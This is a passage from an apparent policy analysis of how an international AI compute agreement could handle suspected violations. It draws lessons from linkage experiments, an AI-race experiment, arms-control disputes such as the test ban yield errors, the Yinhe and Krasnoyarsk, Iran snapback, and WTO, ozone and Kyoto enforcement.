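In the experiment, players voted on whether to link the two issues. Under a unilateral rule, a single vote in favour made everyone play the linked game. Under a multilateral rule, the link took effect only if enough players supported it to pass the tipping point. Groups attempted linkage more often under the unilateral rule, but they were less likely to coordinate successfully. Players earned more overall under the multilateral rule, especially when trade was worth little compared with the public good.

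The comparison is useful for proposals in which one powerful state threatens trade restrictions to bring others into an AI agreement. Such a threat may start a tariff war without gaining enough members. A treaty could instead delay its trade measures until a set number of states had joined. The game leaves out false alarms, so it does not test the contagion between issues seen in the linkage models.

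Experiments on pairs of players also give only qualified support for linkage. Laferrière, Montez, Roux and Thöni studied people who play several games with the same partner, and in their paper's title they describe such contact as a double-edged sword for cooperation. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025) found some evidence among students in Britain that playing two games at once reduces cooperation. Linking issues in an agreement may therefore have spillovers that the agreement's designers did not intend.

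### Falling behind in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people choose between speed and safety. They analysed data from 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs, who each played a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average.

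The player with more steps at the end won a prize worth about 50 times the usual payoff from a round of mutual Unsafe play, but the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

The experiment did not confirm Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. One explanation is that a small lead was enough to win. Against a rival who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds won the whole prize with a setback risk of at most 10%, even in the riskiest treatment.

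The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis and is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). When players' first moves were left out, the effect was slightly smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that averaged over the players' previous moves, those in the lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

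The rival's last move was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen it, and this pattern held across the versions of the analysis. This is a correlation, though, because the experimenters did not control the rivals' moves.

If falling behind does encourage risk-taking, sanctions that slow one side have a drawback that the models leave out. Suppose that monitors wrongly accuse state B and the other members cut its compute allowance. B then falls behind even though everyone has complied, and players seemed to turn to Unsafe development when they were behind. If this raised B's gain from cheating from 10 to 13, the minimal sufficient sanction would rise from about 22 to 29. Handing B's allowance to a rival, which wasted little in the repeated-game models, would widen the gap further.

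If B really has cheated, though, reducing its allowance may only remove a lead it should not have had. Members could therefore begin with inspections or financial penalties, which leave each side's position in the race nearly unchanged, and cut compute once the evidence is strong. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it included no sanctions or false alarms, players saw each other's moves perfectly, and the setback hurt only the winner.

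### Where behaviour matches the models

The models mostly predict the direction of behaviour correctly. People cooperate more when the rewards make cooperation an equilibrium and less when signals are noisy, and heavier sanctions can deter more people. The models predict the size of sanctions less reliably. In Ambrus and Greiner's noisy game, a player gained 10 points by keeping the 20 points instead of contributing them, so the smallest sufficient sanction was 10 / 0.9, or about 11 points. Players recorded as not contributing lost less than that on average, about 7 points under mild sanctions and 10 under severe ones.

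Contributors expected to lose something too, so free riding added only about 5 points to the expected loss under mild sanctions and 8 under severe ones. Players nevertheless contributed 80% of the time under severe sanctions. They may have feared that the others would stop contributing, as in the repeated-game models, or they may have preferred to cooperate. The minimal sufficient sanction probably overstates the sanction needed for people with either motive, though a government that expected a decisive lead might have neither.

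People also learn less from noisy games than the models assume. In Fudenberg and colleagues' treatment with a benefit of 8, about 23% of players always defected, although this earned almost 30% less than the best strategy. Many of them hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to discover that it earned more. Similarly, a government convinced that its rivals were cheating could treat every false alarm as confirmation.

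The experiments differ most from the models on the standard of proof. In the models, members are reluctant to act on weak evidence, but the players in Grechenig and colleagues' experiment punished more readily as the evidence got worse. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that rules should restrict sanctions when information is poor, for example by setting a high standard of proof. States that lose money by imposing sanctions may behave more like the members in the models, but an agreement that fixed its standard of proof in advance would guard against both too much reluctance and too much readiness to punish.

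## The arms control record: responses to suspected violations

Governments have accused one another of breaking arms control agreements for decades. In a few cases, later evidence shows whether the accused state was guilty, and so how the response affected a guilty or an innocent state. The stakes were far higher than in laboratory experiments, but no experimenter set the error rates, and the truth sometimes took years to come out.

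### A biased yardstick for nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both said they were observing it from the 1970s, although the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. During the 1980s, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The accusations were probably false, and *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces them to how American analysts estimated yields.

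Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion of 150 kilotons, but they could not measure its yield directly. Analysts took the height of the first waves to arrive and converted it into a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. They then worked out the yield q from a formula of the form

magnitude = A + B log q + bias correction

They fitted A and B to American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, whose yields they knew. Hot rock deep under both sites weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so a Soviet explosion produced larger waves than an American one of the same yield. Without a correction for this difference, the formula would overestimate Soviet yields.

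American scientists had known since the 1960s that the Nevada formula could overestimate the yield of explosions elsewhere. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. But in 1976 the Air Force centre that monitors nuclear tests began to report Soviet explosions well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claim. A year later, the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting. It recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests.

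Half a correction can leave a large error. Suppose that the bias in Kazakhstan was as large as the one in Alaska, where the formula overstated the yield 3.75 times. Suppose also that 95% of correctly calibrated readings fall between half and twice the true yield, which was the accuracy that American officials quoted. A Soviet test exactly at the limit would then look like this:

| Correction applied | Typical reading | Chance of a reading above 300 kilotons |
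| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 150 kilotons | 2.5% |
| Half | 290 kilotons | 46% |
| None | 560 kilotons | 96% |

More readings of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake, because they would have contained the same error. The estimates came out too high for test after test, which looked like a pattern of cheating.

Officials also misread the random part of the error. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might have been twice as large. With correct calibration, a 300-kiloton test would give such a low reading only once in 40 times, so a government planning to cheat could not count on getting one. In 1988 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defended the charge by arguing that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. That treats uncertainty as evidence of guilt, much as the players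 in Grechenig and colleagues' experiment punished more when their information was worse.

Some critics thought the correction was a mistake. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* describes it as a way of explaining violations away, and points out that within a year Soviet tests again seemed to exceed the limit by a factor of two. If the bias was as large as the one in Alaska, the half left uncorrected would produce readings of about that size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account for geology.

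After correction for the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests are still estimated above 150 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine find that all are within the scatter expected if none exceeded that limit. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of past tests. For four of them, estimates from a different type of seismic wave, recorded in Norway, agreed with the published figures to within 30%. This is fairly strong evidence against systematic cheating. It cannot rule out occasional small excesses, but the treaty allowed for one or two slight accidental breaches a year.

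The United States imposed no formal sanction, so the main harm from the accusation was delay. The treaty provided for an exchange of test data that would have helped calibrate the Soviet site, but only after ratification. Suspicion of cheating helped delay ratification, and the exchange took place in 1988, twelve years late. Both governments were already observing the treaty, but they spent most of the 1980s renegotiating how to verify it.

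Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay negotiations on one. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union to show that a ban could be monitored, so the two are not neutral about the opponents' motives. If they are right, better calibration alone would not have ended the dispute, because some of the accusers did not want it to end.

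The Reagan administration preferred an on-site method that measured how quickly the shock wave crushed a buried cable. In a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, this method gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for an American test, which was over the limit, while Soviet seismic stations measured 140. The US government announced that the test complied with the treaty, though for years it had not given the Soviet Union the same benefit of the doubt.

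An AI agreement could have the same problem if monitors calibrated a power meter on American data centres and then used it on Chinese ones with different chips and cooling. Members could reduce the risk by exchanging calibration data before monitoring begins. If the exchange depends on good relations, as it did under the test ban, members won't get the data when relations are bad, which is when they need it most.

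### The search of the *Yinhe*

In July 1993 American intelligence agencies received a report that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, later described the affair in an interview excerpted in van Heijst's *Spy vs Spy* (2018). Officials thought the intelligence was excellent. The CIA feared that China would get rid of the evidence if warned, so the United States did not confront China until the ship had left Chinese ports.

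China denied the charge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* (1993), the US Navy shadowed the ship for more than a month. Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the manifest but could not open it because the crew had packed the containers too tightly. China eventually agreed to a joint inspection at the Saudi port of Dammam. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens, and a search of the others found no chemicals either.

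The Chinese government demanded an apology and $13 million in damages, but the State Department only called the incident "unfortunate" (Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*). The damage to American credibility probably mattered more. Tkacik, who still considered China's record on weapons sales poor, recalled that Chinese officials afterwards brought up the *Yinhe* whenever the United States presented intelligence about such sales. The failed accusation therefore made it easier for China to dismiss later ones that may have been true.

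It is unclear whether the original report was false. According to the Stanford University News Service, Hua Di, a Chinese arms specialist at Stanford, said that the Chinese took the chemicals off the ship before it sailed and assumed that the American agent would tell Washington. Tkacik never found out whether the Americans had been deliberately deceived or just unlucky. If Hua was right, the intelligence was accurate when the agent sent it but out of date when the United States acted on it. Similarly, inspectors who arrived at a suspected AI cluster weeks after a tip could find an empty building and learn little about what it had contained.

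Even so, the inspection kept the mistake from becoming much worse. Tkacik had heard that Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, was planning to stop the ship at sea. A forced seizure would have been harder to put right than a search that ended with a signed certificate clearing the cargo. But a government that demands a special inspection takes a risk, because it may find nothing, as the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) observed with the *Yinhe* as an example. Routine inspections avoid this risk because nobody has to make an accusation first.

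### A radar and a missile

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles. It required new early-warning radars to be built along a country's borders and face outwards, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors. In 1983 the United States used satellites to discover a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space.

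The Krasnoyarsk radar was a real violation, but it was less sinister than many Americans feared. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, who say the military chose the site because building at a permitted location in the far north would have been extremely difficult and expensive. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a classified CIA report that came to a similar conclusion in 1986. Hardliners in Washington meanwhile treated the radar as part of a plan to fight a nuclear war. Monitors can therefore be right that a state has broken a rule but wrong about why, and a sanction based on the supposed motive may be far too large.

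The Reagan administration protested for years but stayed in the ABM Treaty. Soviet leaders tried to avoid demolishing the radar by letting members of Congress visit it in 1987, offering to stop construction for a year and proposing to turn it into an international space centre. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze also offered to dismantle it if both sides promised to stay in the treaty for an agreed period. The United States insisted on dismantlement. It also tied progress in strategic nuclear arms talks to the issue, according to Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity in Asia Times.

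In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to remove the radar without conditions, and demolition began the following May (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990)). Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the decision would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to an agreement on strategic weapons (Los Angeles Times (1989)).

This was a form of linkage, but the United States withheld a new agreement that Moscow wanted and left the existing one in force. If the accusation had been false, the two sides would have lost time on the strategic talks but kept the limits on missile defence. However, six years passed between the discovery of the radar and the Soviet promise to remove it. That delay was tolerable for an unfinished radar, but it would be far too long for an AI breakout.

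The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of violating it by deploying the 9M729, a cruise missile that it said could fly more than 500 kilometres. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far, but neither the Obama nor the Trump administration accepted the denial. In February 2019 the United States announced that it would withdraw, and Russia followed. The treaty ended that August, and Russia kept its missiles.

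Rühle credited the success at Krasnoyarsk to consistent American pressure and recommended the same approach to the INF dispute. Pressure mattered, since the Soviet government tried hard to keep the radar and gave it up only after the alternatives had failed. But the pressure had been much the same for years. In a November 1987 memo, published by George Washington University, senior Soviet officials still treated dismantlement as a last resort, to be traded for ten more years of the ABM Treaty. By 1989 Gorbachev badly wanted a strategic arms agreement, and the radar was an obstacle to it.

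Russian leaders seem to have valued the INF Treaty much less. Krepon guesses that the Russian military wanted to recover weapons that Gorbachev had given up, and that some in the Pentagon were also glad to be free of the limits. If Krepon is right, ending the treaty hardly punished Russia, which may even have welcomed it.

The violations also differed in how easy they were to observe. Satellites could watch the demolition of a single enormous radar, but a mobile missile is easy to hide and its range is not visible from outside. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had once checked every truck that left a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. But that arrangement lasted only thirteen years, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), and ended long before the 9M729 dispute.

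We cannot tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most, though the best explanation seems to be how much the violator stood to gain from continued cooperation. Famous cases are also an unusual sample. Most American complaints about Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty concerned ambiguities in the text, which the two sides settled by agreeing on how to interpret it, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). Few people remember such disputes, and the record omits both undetected violations and cheating that a government considered but decided against. We therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how often alarms are false or to tell whether heavier sanctions deter more cheating.

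### Sanctions that return automatically

The United States had to decide for itself how to respond in each of these disputes. When a response depends on a vote in the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto it. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran designed a mechanism called snapback to get around this problem. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council suspended its sanctions on Iran.

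The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* explains the procedure. Any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and the other members could not use a veto to stop them returning.

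Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2025. The Security Council failed to pass a resolution extending the sanctions relief, so the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China opposed this but could not stop it.

Russia and China had more success in obstructing enforcement of the sanctions. Both governments deny that the sanctions are in force, arguing that the Western states lost the right to use snapback through their own conduct, including the US withdrawal from the agreement in 2018. The Council committee that should oversee the sanctions has no chair and cannot work. In September 2026 Russia and China also vetoed an extension of the mandate for a panel of experts to monitor violations, after rejecting eight candidates for it in April (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of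 Iran* (2026)). Under snapback, no state could veto the decision to impose sanctions, but carrying them out still required the cooperation of states that objected.

Its effect on inspections is hard to isolate because the largest loss of access came before it. On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

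Inspectors regained some access after snapback. By November 2025, they had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to a statement by the head of the IAEA (2025). By the following February, they had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the bombing, except a power plant still under construction (Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026)). Iran did not let them into any of the bombed facilities.

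A new war began on 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA reported that its inspectors had since visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant (Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026)). They returned there in September, but in November the agency still had no access to other key facilities. It could not conclude that Iran's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. Before the first attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

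Snapback therefore neither ended inspections at the undamaged sites nor got inspectors into the bombed ones. The military attacks probably harmed monitoring more. The IAEA had planned to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. In its November 2026 report, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not continue while the US president was threatening further attacks. A strike on a suspected data centre could likewise destroy evidence of how it had been used and give the accused state a reason to keep inspectors out of its other data centres.

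The IAEA board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council. All the old sanctions were already back in force, so the report had no automatic consequence. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes further Council action as unlikely because Russia and China could veto it.

Snapback has two other weaknesses as a model for AI agreements. It restores every sanction at once, whatever the size of the breach, and it lets the accuser judge whether a breach is significant. Snapback makes a response to a real violation more likely, but it would also make a sanction for a false alarm hard to stop. Members of an AI agreement would run less risk if they made inspections automatic but required a separate decision, with a higher standard of evidence, to impose sanctions.

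### How much doubt to accept

Before signing, negotiators also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some suspicious events would need an on-site inspection. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable, not technical calculations.

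A made-up example illustrates how the number of inspections affects the sanction needed to deter cheating. Suppose that seismographs recorded 70 ambiguous events a year, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors picked which events to visit at random. Three inspections would catch at least one of the tests 20% of the time, and seven would do so 42% of the time. If inspectors never mistook an earthquake for a test, the minimal sufficient sanction would be about 5 times the gain from cheating with three inspections and 2.4 times with seven, or about half as large.

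The two sides also disagreed about other matters, such as how inspectors would work, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Demanding more certainty therefore had a drawback, since underground testing remained legal. Choosing how much certainty to demand is like setting an alarm threshold, except that rejecting a doubtful agreement meant having no agreement on this kind of test.

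In a June 2026 study for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 verification and compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time, and these institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar system for a multilateral AI agreement, with inspections when something looks wrong and continuous monitoring of compute.

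These figures describe what treaties provide for, not which arrangements caught more cheating or raised fewer false alarms. Some treaties let a state request a challenge inspection of another state it suspects, but states have tended not to do so when the suspect has a great power as its patron. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that anomalies in compute data should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would also have helped with the *Yinhe*, where much of the damage came from the publicity. The test ban dispute suggests checking the instruments for bias before letting them trigger inspections.

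More inspections also give away more secrets. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival complies, but that access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when a state cannot monitor from outside, and when permitted and forbidden activities take place in the same building.

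Missile silos are fairly easy to monitor because they are large, fixed and visible from above. Biological weapons are much harder, since a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the plant around it may hold commercial secrets. Large AI data centres fall between the two, because they are visible from outside but the same cluster may serve companies, researchers and the military. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. If Coe and Vaynman are right, most existing treaties cover weapons that states could monitor without revealing too much, so the record of those treaties would make monitoring look easier than it would be for AI.

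The participation condition in the earlier models left this cost out. If access costs a compliant state s per period in lost security, the condition becomes

v ≥ αF + s

The smallest sufficient sanction against State B was about 22, so B would lose an average of 1.1 per period to false alarms if it complied. Suppose that more intrusive inspections raised the detection probability from 50% to 80% and cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%. The sanction could then fall to about 13, and B would lose only 0.1 per period to false alarms. That is 1 unit less per period, but B would still prefer the noisier monitoring if the extra inspections exposed secrets worth more than that.

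The other members might still insist on the inspections. Withholding B's chips, a loss of 15 units, could deter cheating with the better monitoring but not with the worse. In this example, accuracy is valuable mainly because it makes a confined sanction large enough to deter cheating, and an honest state benefits little from fewer false alarms.

The essay in War on the Rocks suggests limiting the security risk by designing monitoring to reveal whether a state complied and little else. For example, chips might prove cryptographically how much computation they had done without disclosing the training method. The inspected state could also check what data the monitors had collected and kept. Nobody yet knows whether such a system would withstand a determined government. Monitors could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so a state would have to consider what its rivals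 might eventually learn from it.

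## The trade, climate and ozone record: proportionate and linked penalties

In the arms control disputes, the accuser usually judged for itself whether its rival had cheated and how to respond. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) leave both questions largely to panels of independent experts. Under WTO rules, a sanction also has to match the harm, and it should normally fall in the same area of trade as the breach.

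### Equivalent retaliation

If a panel finds a breach, WTO dispute rules give the losing state a reasonable period to correct it, usually no more than 15 months. If it doesn't, the winner can negotiate for compensation, which the loser may refuse. The winner can then ask to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits, such as low tariffs. The other members have to allow this unless everyone, including the winner, agrees to reject the request, so no single state can veto the sanction, as with snapback.

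The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm the winner suffers, and arbitrators set the figure if the two sides disagree. The winner should first try to retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred. All goods count as one sector, so a state can answer a barrier against its beef with a tariff on motorcycles, but services fall into eleven sectors. If retaliation in the same sector would not be "practicable or effective", the winner may turn to other sectors under the same agreement. If that would not work either, and the circumstances are "serious enough", it may suspend obligations under a different agreement. For example, it could respond to a breach over services by suspending protection of the loser's patents.

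WTO retaliation must be equivalent to the harm, which makes it a proportionate sanction but does not ensure that it exceeds what the violator gains. WTO arbitrators accept that retaliation should induce the losing state to comply, but they have held that it still may not exceed the harm. Tijmes finds in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations* that arbitrators setting the level of retaliation have generally put restoring the balance between the two states ahead of inducing compliance. Spamann doubts in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice* that retaliation restores any balance.

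WTO remedies also do not cover past harm. Vidigal (2025), in *Not So Member-Driven After All*, traces this to the secretariat of the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which developed the approach in the 1950s and 1960s. A state that removes an illegal tariff before its deadline owes nothing for the years it was in force. In the compliance condition, F is therefore zero for any violation that ends in time, however large g is.

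This procedure protects states well against wrongful sanctions, because a mistaken accusation does a state little harm until a panel has ruled and the deadline has passed. It would enforce a compute limit poorly, because the twenty hidden sites in the earlier example needed about nine and a half months to pass 10²⁷ FLOP and could finish the run before a 15-month deadline expired.

### Antigua's unused award

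Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 100,000 people, complained to the WTO in 2003 that American laws against foreign gambling websites broke a US promise to open its market. Antigua won in 2005 on a narrow point. The United States had shown that its laws were necessary to protect public morals, but not that it applied them equally to foreign and American firms that took bets on horse races. The United States had until April 2006 to comply, and in 2007 a WTO panel found that it had not done so.

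Antigua then asked to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year. The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007) put the harm at no more than $0.5 million and pointed out that the request was nearly four times Antigua's gross domestic product. The arbitrators' decision, the WTO's *United States* (2007), set the figure at $21 million, which was 0.6% of Antigua's request and 42 times the US estimate.

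Much of the gap came from different assumptions about how the United States would have complied. Antigua assumed that it would have opened its whole online gambling market, while all but one of the arbitrators assumed that it would have opened only betting on horse races. Members of an AI agreement would find a proportionate sanction even harder to calculate, because they would have to estimate the harm from a secret training run that might have led to nothing or to a decisive lead.

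The arbitrators also had to decide where Antigua could retaliate. Antigua bought about $100 million of services a year from the United States, so in theory it could have retaliated by restricting $21 million of them. But these were mainly transport, travel and insurance, and Antigua's economy depended on tourism, so restrictions would have raised costs for Antiguans and barely affected Americans. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights instead. They relied on a 2000 decision about a similar problem in Ecuador's dispute with the European Union over bananas.

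In the linkage models, states link issues to make a sanction larger. Here the sanction was fixed at $21 million, and linkage only reduced what Antigua would lose by imposing it. Antigua might have profited, for instance by selling American films without paying for the rights. Park's model suggests that states are more willing to punish when they gain by it.

Antigua has not used the award. It received formal permission to retaliate in January 2013 (Intellectual Property Watch, *Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection*, 2013) but had not done so by 2014 (Intellectual Property Watch, *Bark But No Bite*, 2014). *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (New, 2017) reported that the unpaid damages had reached about $200 million and that the United States had offered about $2 million. American officials replied in 2018 that Antigua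 had made extreme demands and that WTO rules did not provide for payments. As of January 2025 Antigua had received nothing, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025). A senior Antiguan official thought a settlement might take another generation, and added that the United States was still the country's most important trading partner.

That dependence probably explains much of Antigua's restraint. Wohl's short analysis of the case, *The Antigua-United States*, also notes that suspending intellectual property rights is difficult and costly to manage. The award was therefore not very credible. It was also not severe, since $21 million a year is almost nothing to the American economy, and linkage could not make up for both weaknesses.

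Several states acting together could impose a larger sanction, but equivalence makes this difficult because it ties each state's retaliation to its own loss. In a current dispute over American duties on Spanish olives, arbitrators measured the harm to Spain alone, although the EU had brought the case. In USTR's *Statements by the United States* (2025), the American government argues that the EU may therefore retaliate only against goods entering Spain, since the duties may have helped other members, such as Greece, sell more olives. If an AI agreement copied the equivalence rule, states unharmed by a violation could not help punish it.

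### Appeals that nobody hears

The loser of a WTO case can appeal to the Appellate Body, and the winner cannot retaliate until the appeal is over. The United States has blocked appointments to the body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a loser can now prevent sanctions indefinitely by appealing. The WTO's founders took away each member's veto over sanctions but let any member block the appointment of judges, which has proved nearly as effective a way to stop sanctions.

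The United States has used this route itself. In January 2026 a panel ruled against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act that favoured American-made components, and the United States appealed (Naidu, *Into the Void*, 2026). It had just blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to fill the vacancies (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). By 24 November 2026 it had blocked it 102 times, against the wishes of 132 members (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

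The American objection is essentially about false alarms. The US government says that the Appellate Body invented obligations that members had never accepted, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Whether or not it is right, a powerful member came to believe that the Appellate Body was ruling against it wrongly, and found that it could disable that body without leaving the organisation. The participation condition accounts for states that leave an agreement because of wrongful sanctions, but not for states that stay and stop the sanctions from working.

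Many WTO disputes still end in agreement. By March 2026, 61 members had joined an interim arrangement in which they promise to take appeals to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body, which no longer functions, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Over the previous two years, members had brought 22 new cases, accepted five panel reports without appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves. In June the EU and Indonesia agreed on a procedure that required them to suspend an arbitration over sanctions (EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting* (2026)). Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala calls it a myth that the system is not functioning (The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026)).

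These figures suggest that governments often comply without an enforceable threat. But the interim arrangement binds only states that choose to join it, and the United States has not.

### Ozone, climate and budget deficits

Three agreements outside trade law show that penalties can work very differently depending on who has to impose them and what a violator would lose by leaving.

| Agreement | Main penalty | Who has to act | What a state loses by leaving |
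| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Loss of aid and trading rights | A meeting of the members | Trade in the restricted chemicals, and aid |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Larger emission cuts in the next period | A standing committee | Access to emissions trading |
| EU deficit rules (1997) | Fines | Finance ministers | Membership of the EU |

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members may not trade these chemicals with states outside the agreement, and since the early 1990s a fund has helped developing countries pay for the switch to substitutes. A state that stayed out would have lost its suppliers and customers as well as the aid. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

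The members also combined aid with pressure when Russia announced in 1995 that it could not stop producing CFCs on time. They restricted the countries to which Russia could export, and donors tied their money to a timetable for closing its CFC factories. Russia ended production in 2000.

Linkage explains much of this success, and the severity of the penalties mattered much less. The trade limits and the aid raised the value of membership, v, so countries had a reason to join even if they cared little about ozone. The threat was also credible, because refusing to buy CFCs from outsiders cost the members almost nothing and protected their own producers of substitutes. The task was fairly easy, though, since a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and soon had substitutes to sell, whereas nobody has a harmless substitute for frontier AI.

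The protocol has also survived at least one serious violation that monitors could not immediately trace. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later showed that a large part of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and emissions soon fell again without any formal sanction. If there were an unexplained shortfall in the world's count of AI chips, members would also have to find out who was responsible, but they might have less than six years to do it.

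Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012. A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus a penalty of 30%. Since the periods were about five years apart, this was like borrowing emission rights at about 5.4% interest a year (1.3^(1/5) ≈ 1.054). A government that expected to be out of office by the next period might well have accepted those terms.

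Countries also had to negotiate their limits for the next period, so one that expected a penalty could ask for a more generous limit or refuse to accept any. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it would leave. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, and it never faced the penalty. A heavier penalty would only have given Canada a stronger reason to leave, so the problem was the penalty's lack of credibility. Canada could leave with little loss because Kyoto, unlike Montreal, did not link membership to trade in goods.

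A smaller Kyoto sanction did work. In 2008 the enforcement committee suspended Greece from emissions trading because its system for measuring emissions was inadequate. Greece improved the system and regained its rights within months. The committee could impose this sanction without waiting for another negotiation, and Greece could easily end it by complying.

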